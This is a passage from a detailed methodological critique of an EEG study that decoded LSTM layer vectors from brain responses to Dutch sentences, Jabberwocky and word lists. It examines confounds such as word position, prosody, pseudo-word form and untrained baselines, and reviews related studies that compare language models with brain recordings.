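The decoder's failure on word lists is better evidence that word position alone does not explain the result. The first word of a list also follows silence, and the network's state moves away from its neutral start whatever the words are, so a decoder that relied only on position should have worked on the lists too.

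But position is less useful in the word lists, which come in two orders, so the first word is a noun in some items and a verb in others. In the sentences, a decoder that recovers position can infer word class from it. The EEG may also mark position more clearly in sentences, where listeners build up a meaning from word to word. The researchers report the ordering test only for the Sentence vectors. Running it on the Word-list vectors would take minutes, and a result near 80% would make the failure on word lists much more convincing.

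### Controls for position

The simplest control is to sort the test pairs into groups and score each separately. Both clauses run adjective, subject, verb, object, so two words can differ in position and still have the same grammatical role:

| Type of pair | Example | Share of random pairs | Score if the decoder uses only role | Score if it uses only position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | *mannen* and another item's second word | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
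| Same role, other clause | *mannen* and *honden* | 1/8 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Different role | *mannen* and *bouwen* | 6/8 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |

This needs no new decoders. Random pairing gives only about eight same-position pairs among 64, but the researcher can score every possible pair. With 16 held-out items, each division of the data then has 960 same-position pairs.

The second control is a permutation test that shuffles only within positions. For each of the eight positions, the researcher randomly reassigns the 80 layer vectors among the 80 items. The EEG for *honden* may then be paired with the vector for another item's second subject, but never with a verb's. The rest of the test stays the same. The shuffled scores now centre on the score that position and word class would produce alone, rather than on 0.5. If they averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.016, LSTM2's 0.600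 would have a p-value of about 0.11. Shuffling whole sentences is even stricter, because it also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring words.

The third control removes position by regression. With one column for each position, this amounts to subtracting an average:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \bar{x}_{p(i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_{p(i)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{p(i)}$ and $\bar{y}_{p(i)}$ are the mean EEG row and mean layer vector of the training words at the same position as word $i$. The decoder then has to predict how the vector for *honden* differs from the mean vector for second subjects.

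Every item has the same structure, so all three controls remove nearly all the syntax when they remove word position. A decoder that still beat chance would be using something particular to the word or sentence, such as its meaning, rather than its grammar. These controls could therefore strengthen the claim that LSTM2 carries meaning, but they cannot support the claim that LSTM1 carries syntax.

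Testing that claim requires different sentences. Lo and colleagues reversed the words within each phrase, turning "white sheep eat grass" into "sheep white grass eat". This removed the structure but kept the sequence of word classes equally regular. In 31 Mandarin speakers, the EEG responses at the phrase and sentence rates disappeared. The same reversal would not work for the Dutch sentence *lange mannen bouwen huisjes*, because it gives *mannen lange huisjes bouwen*, which is a correct subordinate clause ("that men build long houses"). Another fixed order, such as *mannen huisjes lange bouwen*, would work.

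### How much position explains in other studies

In encoding studies, researchers can enter position as a rival predictor and ask how much the language model adds. Feghhi and colleagues compute the share of the model's explained variance that a simple set of features also explains:

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{both} - R^2_{simple}}{R^2_{model}}\right) \times 100\%$$

If the simple features explain 0.08 of the variance, the model 0.10 and the two together 0.10, the model adds 0.02 and $\Omega$ is 80%. Ordinary ridge regression tends to ignore a few columns placed among thousands, so the researchers gave the small set its own penalty. A decoder that adds eight position columns to 12,800 EEG columns would also need a separate penalty for the position columns.

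In the recordings of people reading eight-word sentences, word position accounted for 81.6% of what trained GPT2-XL explained. Hadidi and colleagues got a similar figure, and adding GPT2-XL to the simple features improved prediction at only about 4.7% of electrodes. In their fMRI data on passages, sentence position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what static word vectors explained, but over 80% of what vectors built to carry only syntax explained. Position therefore seems to threaten claims about syntax more than claims about word meaning.

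*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) instead removed the models' positional encodings, the numbers that mark each word's place in the text. The study compared 19 transformers with fMRI recordings from six people who read 243 sentences. Setting the encodings to zero lowered the match with the brain by up to 0.4, which Parra takes as a sign that structural information matters. But a transformer without its encodings loses much of its information about word order, and with it much of the grammar, so we cannot tell from the drop whether position or syntax was responsible. On what appear to be the same recordings, Feghhi and colleagues reached about 85% of GPT2-XL's score using only the length of each sentence and its place in the passage. An LSTM has no positional encodings to remove, because its information about position comes from the way its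 state develops.

### Sound

Of the three conditions, the decoder succeeded only on the two that have a sentence melody. Slow brain activity closely follows changes in the loudness of speech, as Coopmans and colleagues note, so the EEG contains information about the sound.

The network receives only letters as input, so sound can help the decoder only through something that the layer vectors also reflect. Spelling is one possibility, because Dutch spelling follows pronunciation fairly closely and the decoder might be matching speech sounds to letters. Hashemzadeh and colleagues give good evidence against this. The decoder failed on the word lists, where letters and sounds correspond perfectly, and on the Embedding and Conv vectors, which contain the letters most directly.

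Their reply does not cover melody. Pitch and loudness change in a regular way over a spoken sentence, so the decoder could use melody to tell how far the sentence has progressed. This cue would be present in Sentence and Jabberwocky but not in Word-list. It would help with the LSTM vectors, which change with a word's position, and much less with the Embedding and Conv vectors, which do not. It would also carry over when the researchers trained on Sentence or Jabberwocky and tested on the other. Melody and position together therefore fit the main pattern of results about as well as syntax does, and the study does not rule them out.

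A direct check is to use the same ridge decoder to predict the same layer vectors from sound instead of EEG, giving it the loudness and pitch of the recording over the same 400 milliseconds for each word. If sound alone scores about 0.58 on normal sentences and Jabberwocky, then EEG that only tracks the sound could reach that score too. The next step would be to predict each electrode's voltage from the sound, subtract the prediction, and decode from what is left.

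The reversed recordings from the original experiment could also serve as a control. The researcher would pair the EEG for each stretch of reversed sound with the vector of the word it came from. Any relationship between the two would have to come from sound or position, since the listeners understood nothing.

New recordings could leave out sentence melody. Lo and colleagues synthesised each one-syllable word separately, compressed it to 240 milliseconds, added 10 milliseconds of silence, and checked that loudness varied only at the syllable rate. *Testing the unitary theory of language lateralization using functional transcranial Doppler sonography* (2019) used English Jabberwocky, with each word recorded separately and one word played every 0.7 seconds, so that intonation did not indicate whether "The tarben yipped a lev near the kruss" was a sentence. That pace would also keep the next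 word out of each 400-millisecond window. Speech made this way would sound unnatural, however.

### Word form

In the Jabberwocky version of *Lange mannen bouwen huisjes en de lieve honden brengen planken*, 31 of the 49 letters in the eight content words stay in place. Listeners who hear *brargen* might think of *brengen*, especially since they also heard the real sentences. The network might also link the two words by their spelling. Jabberwocky would then contain some of the meaning that it is supposed to lack.

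Hashemzadeh and colleagues offer only an anecdote about the listeners, that Dutch speakers typically cannot guess the real word. They point out that decoding from the network failed for the word lists, which keep the meanings of all the words. But a network that repaired *rorden* to *honden* would do so inside a well-formed sentence, so its vectors would resemble the Sentence vectors, which the decoder can predict, rather than the Word-list vectors.

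The failure on Conv does not settle the question either, because the repair could happen in the highway network that comes after Conv. The researchers took no vector from that network.

The researchers cite the near-equal perplexities for Sentence and Jabberwocky as evidence of shared syntax. The network could also produce them by recovering the original words from the pseudo-words, or by hardly using the content words and predicting from position and endings. Swapping pseudo-words between items, so that *rorden*, which resembles *honden*, replaces a pseudo-word in another sentence, and computing the perplexity again would test for recovery without any EEG. A clear rise would mean that the network had been recovering particular words, while a perplexity still near 325 would mean that it had not.

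Recent work on pseudo-words gives reasons to take the problem seriously. In one experiment in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), 60 people saw a real Italian word, such as *alcolismo*, and chose which of two pseudo-words generated with Wuggy (*enfi* or *mavinchi*) was closer in meaning. Their choices agreed with those of fastText, a model that builds word vectors from groups of letters, 66.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People evidently find some meaning in the letters alone. The experiment probably overstates how much meaning an ordinary pseudo-word carries, because the researchers picked pairs that fastText rated very differently.

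Five large language models did the same task with two prompts each, and only one of the ten results beat chance. One possible reason is that such models split words into chunks by frequency. GPT-4o splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, and none of these chunks isolates a cue that links form to meaning in Italian. The network in the Dutch study may still pick up such cues, because it reads single letters and looks for patterns one to several letters wide, much as fastText does.

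Decoding fastText vectors of the pseudo-words from the Jabberwocky EEG could serve as a control, testing whether listeners respond to meaning in the letters. *False memories from nowhere* (2025) explains that fastText gives any string a vector by averaging the vectors of its five-letter groups, counting the start and end of the word as characters. For *rorden*, the groups are the start mark plus *rord*, then *rorde*, *orden*, and *rden* plus the end mark. The real word *honden* contains none of them. Of the eight pairs of real words and pseudo-words in the example sentence, six share no group and the other two share only an ending. The static vectors in the Dutch study come from the same published collection of fastText models, but Hashemzadeh and colleagues left Jabberwocky out of that analysis because they treated the vectors as word-level.

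The pseudo-words may not be new to the network. *Zero-shot pseudowords memorability via representational content analysis* (2026) found 860 of 2,100 English pseudo-words in the text used to train a fastText model. In the Dutch example, *reeve* is also the surname of the actor Christopher Reeve, so it quite likely occurs in Dutch Wikipedia.

Language models can also recover meaning from structure. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced content words with nonsense that didn't resemble the originals, and the models still translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". When they restored only the word "Netherlands" in a post about eating a Dutch bacon raw, the translation came close to the original but described beef instead of bacon.

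Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, measured how closely models' translations of 150 Jabberwockified passages matched the originals. The similarity between translation and original averaged 0.59, compared with 0.43 between the translation and a random passage of the same genre. Translations were no worse on average when every content word was replaced with "BLANK". Passages with more function words were easier to translate, and longer context helped. People can also infer some meaning from nonsense text. After reading a nonsense story of about 600 words once, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which stood for "cricket", compared with none of those who had not seen the story.

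This kind of recovery is unlikely in the Dutch study. Only reasoning models managed it well, and base models, trained only to predict text, could not do it at all. A three-layer LSTM is far weaker than either. The Dutch items are also ten words long, with two function words and no surrounding story. Resemblance to the original words is the more realistic route.

It is unclear whether listeners took that route. *GRASP*, an EEG study that uses spoken pseudo-word sentences as a low-meaning baseline, cites earlier work in which real content words evoked an N400 but pseudo-words in correct sentences did not. This suggests that listeners do not look for a meaning in pseudo-words. However, Coopmans and colleagues found a larger N400 in Jabberwocky than in normal sentences, which suggests that listeners look for a meaning but fail to find one.

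A new study could avoid most of this by choosing pseudo-words that share only their endings with the originals, and by asking listeners afterwards which real words came to mind. It could also add a fourth condition, lists of shuffled pseudo-words, which lack both word meaning and structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes such lists. If a decoder worked on them, word form would be enough to explain the Jabberwocky result.

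### Architecture

Even a network with random weights computes each state from the current word and the previous state, so its vectors reflect the word's form, the words before it, and roughly how far the sentence has run. They also carry some information about word class through spelling. Each letter has a fixed random vector, so words that end in *-en* get partly similar vectors, and most Dutch adjectives in the items end in *-e*. A decoder might therefore beat chance on such a network even though the network has learned nothing.

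The usual safeguard is an untrained baseline. Researchers initialize the same architecture with random weights several times, run the stimuli through each copy, and repeat the whole decoding analysis. Only the part of the trained network's score above this baseline can be credited to training. Hashemzadeh and colleagues report no such baseline.

*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) used fMRI from 51 people who listened to *The Little Prince*. All the untrained networks predicted brain activity above chance. The LSTM did best among the untrained contextual networks, with an average correlation of about 0.063, and four layers did no better than one. But it only matched a model that gave each word a fixed random vector. Both apparently worked because a repeated word gets a similar vector and evokes a similar brain response each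 time. Training improved every network, transformers most of all.

Repeated words probably matter less in the Dutch data. If they were enough for decoding, the decoder should have worked on Conv, which gives a word the same vector every time. Position is the more likely source of an untrained model's score. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in all three of their datasets. An untrained transformer adds the same random vector to every word at a given position, which makes those words' vectors more alike. An untrained LSTM would pick up position more indirectly, through a state that changes with each word.

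The baseline matters for the ranking of the layers as well as for their scores. If LSTM2 also beat LSTM1 and LSTM3 in untrained networks, its lead could not be evidence that training had taught it to encode meaning.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't show which of the things learned in training matter, so intermediate controls help. Parra tested three transformers trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences instead of text, and the match with the brain vanished. For the Dutch study, a closer control would be the same character network trained on the same million Wikipedia sentences with the words in each sentence shuffled. It would learn Dutch spelling, vocabulary and topics but no word order. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* found that large models handle hierarchical grammars better than linear ones even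 in Jabberwocky, so there is learned grammar to detect in such sentences. If the network trained on shuffled text predicted the Jabberwocky EEG as well as the original did, it would be very unlikely that the decoder was using learned grammar.

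## What other studies of language models and EEG add

The Dutch study decoded layer vectors from short, artificial sentences. Other researchers have related language models to brain recordings using continuous stories, single numbers for each word, or much larger networks. Their results bear on whether a recurrent network represents grammatical information that the brain also uses, how long a layer's information stays decodable, and which layer best matches the brain recordings.

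### Grammar as a predictor

*Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search* (Hale, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) uses a language model with built-in grammar. This model, a recurrent neural network grammar, constructs the phrases of a sentence while it generates the words. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word or closes a phrase. For "the hungry cat", it opens a noun phrase, adds the three words and closes the phrase. It then merges the vectors of the parts into one vector for the whole phrase, a step called composition.

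The first words of a sentence often fit several structures, so the program keeps up to $k$ partial analyses at each word, a method called beam search. The number of steps it takes to extend these analyses to the next word measures grammatical work. The researchers also used the analyses to compute surprisal, $-\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$, which is high for unexpected words, and entropy, the uncertainty over the competing analyses.

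They then used each measure to predict the EEG of 33 people who listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The regressions covered the one second after each content word and controlled for word frequency, position and loudness. The table gives the significant p-values.

| Measure | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 200 | $k$ = 400 | $k$ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser steps | – | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
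| Surprisal | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.049 | – |
| Entropy | – | – | – | 0.014 |
| Change in entropy | – | – | 0.026 | – |

Parser steps predicted a positive wave around 600 milliseconds, similar to the P600. Surprisal predicted an earlier positive wave at the front of the head, around 250 milliseconds. Surprisal from a plain LSTM did not predict the EEG signal at any electrode or time.

The p-values are corrected for the many electrodes and time points, but apparently not for the 24 combinations of measure and beam size. Dividing 0.05 by 24 gives 0.0021, and only the result for parser steps at $k$ = 400 is below that. No measure was significant at $k$ = 800 or 1,000, although the parser is slightly more accurate at those beam sizes.

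A follow-up, which did correct for 24 tests, compared the full grammar with a version without composition, on top of a baseline that included the LSTM's surprisal. Composition improved the prediction of the EEG at the front of the head between 200 and 400 milliseconds (p = 0.0003 to 0.0014). That region came from an earlier analysis of the same recordings, so the evidence for this improvement is weaker than the p-values suggest. For the late wave, the simpler version did nearly as well.

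The timing is useful for the Dutch study because, if building a phrase affects the EEG between 200 and 400 milliseconds, a 400-millisecond window can contain grammatical information. The LSTM's failure is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, because Hale and colleagues trained it on only 24,941 words and tested one number from its output. The layer vectors could still contain grammar that this number doesn't reflect.

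### Predicting the classic responses

*Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model* (Schwartz and Mitchell, 2019) predicts EEG from the model's vectors themselves. It uses recordings of people reading 205 English sentences, summarised as one number per word for each of six standard responses. Stefan Frank and colleagues, who made the recordings, had found that surprisal predicted only the N400.

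The network had two stacks of three LSTM layers, one reading forwards and one backwards. A small additional network combined the vectors for the current and previous words, and a final linear step added the current word's length and log probability. The next table gives the share of variance explained in held-out sentences, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Response | Time window (ms) | Usual interpretation | Both directions | Forward only |
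|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early left anterior negativity | 125–175 | syntax | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Left anterior negativity | 300–400 | syntax | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| N400 | 300–500 | meaning | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Early post-N400 positivity | 400–600 | meaning | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| P600 | 500–700 | syntax | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Post-N400 positivity | 600–700 | meaning | 0.33 | 0.28 |

All the scores were significantly above zero. Schwartz and Mitchell suggest that LSTM surprisal failed for Hale and colleagues because surprisal discards most of what the network has learned.

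That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle it. The better version of the network could see upcoming words and learned from far more text, and the researchers also trained its last LSTM layer on the EEG data. The scores therefore show what an LSTM can learn to represent from text and brain recordings together, rather than from text alone. Hashemzadeh and colleagues left their network unchanged, so their scores don't have this problem. Some of the explained variance must also come from word length and probability, which predict EEG without any LSTM.

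Schwartz and Mitchell also trained the network on several responses at once. This did not improve its predictions of the N400, but predictions of the left anterior negativity and the P600, both linked to syntax, each improved when the network was trained on both. Adding the post-N400 positivity to training also improved predictions of the left anterior negativity, so the results do not cleanly separate syntax from meaning. The gains were only 0.01 to 0.03, and several of the responses overlap in time and share electrodes. They used only the top layer's output, so their results cannot show whether a lower layer is more syntactic.

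### How long an LSTM's information stays decodable

Ling and colleagues asked about time instead of grammar. Their multi-timescale LSTM has units that forget at different, preset speeds. The speed depends on the bias $b$ of the forget gate. If the gate's other inputs are near zero, the gate keeps a share $\sigma(b) = 1/(1+e^{-b})$ of the cell's content at each word, so after $n$ words the share left is $\sigma(b)^n$. Writing this as $e^{-n/T}$ gives

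$$T = \frac{1}{\log(1 + e^{-b})}$$

$T$ is the number of words after which 37% of the content is left. The real gate also depends on the words, so $T$ is nominal. The table shows three examples at the recording's rate of about three words a second.

| $T$ (words) | $b$ | Left after 1 word | After 3 words (1 s) | After 6 words (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.26 | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| 2.7 | 0.80 | 69% | 33% | 11% |
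| 7.4 | 1.93 | 87% | 67% | 44% |

The researchers took vectors from the second of the network's three layers. Its 1,150 units had timescales from 0.17 to 360,000 words. They trained the network on Wikipedia text and then on other books by Lewis Carroll, because the EEG came from the same *Alice* recordings that Hale and colleagues used. They excluded 30 of the 49 listeners, mostly for noisy data, poor comprehension or signs of inattention, and averaged the data from the other 19. They chose 800 content words from the chapter.

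For each word, the researchers recorded the layer vector just before the network received that word, so the vector contains the context and any predictions based on it. The Dutch study recorded the vector after the network received the word. Ridge decoders then predicted the value of each unit from the sliding 100-millisecond windows, which covered six seconds around each word. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values for held-out words.

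Decoding was best around the start of the word, where the correlation peaked near 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of a unit's variance. It's still a real test of the approach, since each listener heard the story only once. The span of above-chance decoding depended on the units' timescale:

| Timescale $T$ (words) | Units | Main span of above-chance decoding |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.2 | 250 | −180 to 790 ms |
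| 1.2 to 2.7 | 250 | from around word onset to about 800 ms |
| 2.7 to 7.4 | 250 | most of the time from −2 to 2 s |
| 7.4 to 7,000 | 392 | 360 ms after word onset |
| above 7,000 | 8 | none |

Static word vectors could be decoded from 70 milliseconds before a word to 690 milliseconds after it. At three words a second, a timescale of 2.7 to 7.4 words is 0.9 to 2.5 seconds, so the longer decoding window is consistent with the network's memory. The researchers conclude that the brain handles short and long timescales similarly to the network. For units with a timescale $T$ below 1.2 words, or 0.4 seconds, decoding lasted about twice as long as $T$, which they interpret as the brain retaining a word longer than the network does.

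To test whether the EEG pattern itself lasts, they trained a decoder at one time and tested it at others. For the fastest units, decoders trained near the start of a word worked for roughly the next second but not after that. For units with timescales of 2.7 to 7.4 words, decoders trained at almost any time between −2 and 2 seconds worked at times up to about a second away.

Decoders trained one second before a word or two seconds after it did significantly worse than chance when tested in between, as if the pattern had reversed. Ling and colleagues suggest that a brain rhythm of about one cycle per second causes this. Their preprocessing could also contribute, because they removed a straight-line trend from every six-second stretch of EEG. What remains must average to zero, so a slow positive shift in one part is offset by a negative one elsewhere. Repeating the analysis without removing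 the trend would show how much of the reversal this step causes.

### Could the method create the long windows?

Brief brain responses are enough to explain the half of the long window that comes before the word. Two seconds before a word, the listener's brain is responding to a word about six places earlier. A unit with a timescale of 7.4 words still holds 44% of what it stored at that earlier word. The decoder can therefore work by detecting the brief response to the earlier word, and units with shorter timescales will have shorter windows. This doesn't explain the half of the window after the word, because two seconds later the listener is hearing words that the network had not yet received when the researchers recorded its state.

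The way they split the data could explain some of the rest. They assigned the 800 words to ten folds at random, although all the words come from one continuous story, so about 99% of test words have at least one neighbouring analysed word in the training set, on average less than a second away. This allows information to leak between neighbouring words, as it would if the Dutch data were split by word. The leak would affect any position of the window and help slow units most, because their values barely change from one word to the next. The first three rows of the table show this pattern. Their permutation test does not guard against the leak, because it shuffled words individually.

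Hale and colleagues checked their regressions on the same recordings and found little remaining correlation (below 0.1) between one content word and the next. But they had filtered out fluctuations below 0.5 Hz. Ling and colleagues kept fluctuations down to 0.1 Hz, so their data probably contain more drift.

The strongest evidence against a leak comes from the slower units. In the group with timescales of 7.4 to 7,000 words, values correlated at about 0.6 at every distance checked, up to 20 words. A leak should have made these units decodable throughout the six seconds, yet they were decodable for only 360 milliseconds. The number of units doesn't explain this, since a group of 250 gave much the same result. So the leak is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may have lengthened the time during which units with timescales of 2.7 to 7.4 words were decodable.

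A reanalysis could divide the story into ten continuous blocks of about 74 seconds and drop the training words within six seconds of the test block. The permutation test could shift the whole sequence of vectors along the story by a random amount, which keeps each vector next to its neighbours but pairs it with the wrong EEG. If the long window still appeared after both changes, it would be good evidence that listeners retain context for seconds.

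The study still raises a problem for the Dutch result. Units within one layer can differ greatly in how long they keep information, which affects how well EEG predicts them. LSTM2 could score higher than LSTM1 without carrying more meaning if it had more units with easily decodable timescales. Sorting the Dutch network's units by their measured autocorrelation and comparing layers within each group would test this.

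### Newer recurrent networks against transformers

Hashemzadeh and colleagues reasonably chose an LSTM, but transformers later did better in most comparisons with human data. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested whether recurrence itself was the reason. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with RWKV and Mamba, two recurrent families that, like an LSTM, compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size state. The models ranged from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text.

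Michaelov and colleagues computed each model's surprisal for words from 12 published experiments, six measuring the N400 and six measuring reading time, and compared how well it fitted the human data. A recurrent model fitted best in all six N400 experiments. Mamba beat Pythia at every size in one of these experiments, at all but one size in three, and at all but two sizes in the others. They conclude that, across all 12 experiments, recurrent models match transformers of similar size and sometimes outperform them.

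So a recurrent model can predict how people respond to words. The plain LSTM's failure in the *Alice* study is more likely due to its tiny training text or the particular EEG analysis. These comparisons use only the model's final output. Two networks could give every word the same surprisal but store grammar in different layers, or spread it across all of them.

### One decoder for every layer

Marquardt and colleagues made the most detailed layer comparison with EEG, using Llama-3.1-8B. One person read about 250,000 words, shown one at a time in varying fonts, while wearing 19 dry electrodes. Each decoder received half a second of EEG and ranked candidate words from the same passage. The score is the percentage of times the correct word ranked in the top ten, minus the percentage expected by chance.

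| Vectors | Picking out the word | Recognising the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Input (word identity only) | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Layer 1 | 11.8 | – |
| Layer 32 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers ranked candidates from many passages and replaced each word's prediction with the prediction for another word from the same passage. The replacement carries no information about the original word, so any remaining gain must come from information about the passage. Deeper layers did better on this test, even though the decoder received the response to only one word.

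The researchers then tested other explanations for the passage effect. Artificial predictions, made by adding noise to the true vectors, gained just 0.4 to 0.7 points. The decoder might also have recognised the recording session, for example from how the cap sat that day, so the researchers borrowed predictions from nearby passages. These kept 32% of the gain when both passages came from the same session and 24% when they came from different ones. Most of the effect therefore comes from the text. The researchers held out whole passages, so neighbouring words could not leak between training and test data.

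A second version of the decoder could also use the EEG of earlier words and each word's position in the sequence. When the researchers hid all the EEG from this version, it still gained 2.3 to 3.6 points on the contextual layers from position alone, but nothing on the input vectors. The Dutch scores show the same difference between vectors with and without context.

The evidence comes from one reader. The researchers also chose each decoder's best training stage on the same data they used for scoring, so the scores are somewhat too high, though the ranking of the layers should hold.

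### Does depth correspond to time?

If a network's layers resemble stages of processing in the brain, deeper layers should match later activity. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, using electrodes implanted in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of the 48 layers of GPT2-XL, they found the delay after word onset at which the layer best predicted brain activity. The correlation between layer depth and delay was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region, and 0.92 and 0.93 in two regions of the temporal lobe. They found no correlation near the auditory cortex.

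Neighbouring layers are very similar, so 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements. Shuffling the layers' order therefore overstates the certainty of the result. A better control replaced the middle layers with blends of the first and last ones. The blends change just as smoothly from layer to layer, but the real layers still gave a clearly higher correlation (p < 0.01). Goldstein and colleagues suggest that stacked recurrent networks might fit the brain better than transformers, because computation unfolds over time in both the brain and recurrent networks.

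Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) partly tested that idea in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*. They used MEG from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and predicted the layer vectors from the brain signal with ridge regression, as in the Dutch study. Averaged over nine models, layer depth and timing correlated at 0.99 across nine layers. The recurrent model Mamba and the partly recurrent RecurrentGemma showed the same order as the transformers, but untrained networks did not.

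The order depended on model size and context length. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the correlation was 0.44 and not significant, while in the largest, with 12 billion, it was 0.96. For a Llama model, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words, and most of the increase came within the first 50 words. The Dutch network is probably closer in size to the smallest Pythia model, and each word in its test items has at most nine words before it, so its three layers may not correspond to stages in the brain.

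The timing results suggest another explanation for LSTM3's low scores. Raugel and colleagues found that the match between brain and model rises around 400 milliseconds after a word begins, which is where the Dutch window ends. If the match with LSTM3 peaks later than the match with LSTM2, the window cuts off more of LSTM3's match. The poorer scores with Hashemzadeh's 600-millisecond window don't rule this out, because the extra readings also add noise. A short sliding window would allow each layer to be scored at the time it matches the EEG best.

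### Which layer matches best

Two other studies also compare layers using EEG. *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) predicted the EEG of English and Chinese readers from 16 language models. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models that take speech as input with EEG from listeners, including the *Alice* recordings.

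| Study | Recording | Best-matching layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | EEG, listening | 2 of 3 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | implanted electrodes, listening | 22 of 48 in the inferior frontal gyrus |
| Raugel and colleagues | MEG, listening | about 60% of the way up |
| Xiao and colleagues | EEG, reading | middle to high |
| Marquardt and colleagues | EEG, reading | 1 or 2 of 32 for single words |
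| Yang and colleagues | EEG, listening | depends on the measure |

Most of these studies agree with the Dutch result that a middle layer matches EEG best. Marquardt and colleagues found a peak in an early layer, using a score that compares words within one passage. The Dutch score and most of the others also reward information about the context, which favours later layers. None of the studies shows one layer specialising in syntax and another in meaning, so they support the claim that LSTM2 matches best more than they support the explanation for it.

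The choice of score can also change the ranking. Yang and colleagues used eight measures of similarity, and both the best layer and the best model differed between them. On the *Alice* data, the larger Ultravox model came first of 12 on distance correlation, which detects any statistical dependence between two sets of vectors, but last on a measure of whether the same pairs of moments are similar in the EEG and in the model. LSTM2's lead of 0.019 on a single pairwise score could easily disappear under another score.

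## What a positive decoding result shows about shared representations

A ranking of layers shows which one best matches the brain under a given score, but not what a match means. If a decoder beats chance on unseen words, and no leak between training and test words explains the score, we can strictly conclude only that some property of the stimuli correlates linearly with both the EEG and the layer vector. The listeners never saw the network's activations and the network received no EEG data, so any link between them must come from the sentences.

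The EEG and the vector don't even have to reflect the same property. Suppose the EEG responds to how long a word takes to say, while the layer vector reflects how common the word is. Common words tend to be short. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between a weighted sum of EEG readings and word length, $\rho$ the correlation between length and frequency, and $r_2$ the correlation between frequency and one entry of the vector. If nothing else connects the EEG to that entry, the two correlate at

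$$r = r_1\,\rho\,r_2$$

Multiplying 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9 gives −0.16. The minus sign doesn't matter because the decoder can reverse its weights, and the magnitude is more than three times the peak correlation of 0.05 that Ling and colleagues found with the *Alice* recordings.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues go further when they write that "LSTMs and the human brain handle nonsensical data similarly". "Handle similarly" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

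| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the Dutch study offers |
|---|---|---|
| The shared property is syntax or meaning | Altered texts or models that rule out position, sound and word form | The three conditions, without a control for position |
| Brain and network encode the property in a similar form | A comparison that penalises differences in format | None, since the swaps compare the brain's responses in two conditions with each other |
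| Brain and network compute the property in a similar way | Matching intermediate steps, and similar effects when something disturbs the input | One disturbance, the pseudo-words |
| The network uses the property | Worse predictions once a researcher removes it from the layer | None |

Showing that a network uses a property does not show that it represents the property as a brain does. A network could rely on grammatical number to choose its next word and still encode number nothing like a brain does. EEG data also cannot show whether the network uses a property, because that depends only on the network.

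### Is the shared property syntax or meaning?

Kauf and colleagues altered the text given to GPT2-XL and measured how much its match with the brain fell. They found that content words mattered most, and that the content had to be fairly specific. Keeping only the nouns lowered the match by 42%, and substituting a different sentence on the same broad topic lowered it by 68%. Scrambling the words lowered it less, and swapping one pair of neighbouring words lowered it by only about 8%.

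Their result for sentences from the same passage, which seemed to match the brain as well as paraphrases did, needs a correction. The test sets often held just one sentence from a passage, so there was no other sentence to exchange it with, and on average 54% of the sentences kept their own vectors. With larger test sets, that share fell to 17%, and the researchers report that the main pattern held.

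We can also learn only so much about the brain by altering sentences in this way. The alterations that lowered the match with the brain recordings most were also those that moved GPT2-XL's vectors furthest from the originals. If a model's sentence vector barely changes with word order, scrambling the words will barely lower the match, however much the reader's brain depends on order. The small drop from scrambling could therefore come from the model, the brain recordings or both.

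Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, changed the training text instead. They made two reduced versions of a 4.4-gigabyte collection of English novels. The semantic version kept only the content words. The syntactic version replaced every word and punctuation mark with a label giving its part of speech, its grammatical features (such as plural or past tense) and the number of phrases that end there. They trained static word vectors (GloVe) and a four-layer GPT-2 on each version and on the full text. For the semantic GPT-2, they also changed how the network encodes position so that it could not recover grammar from word order.

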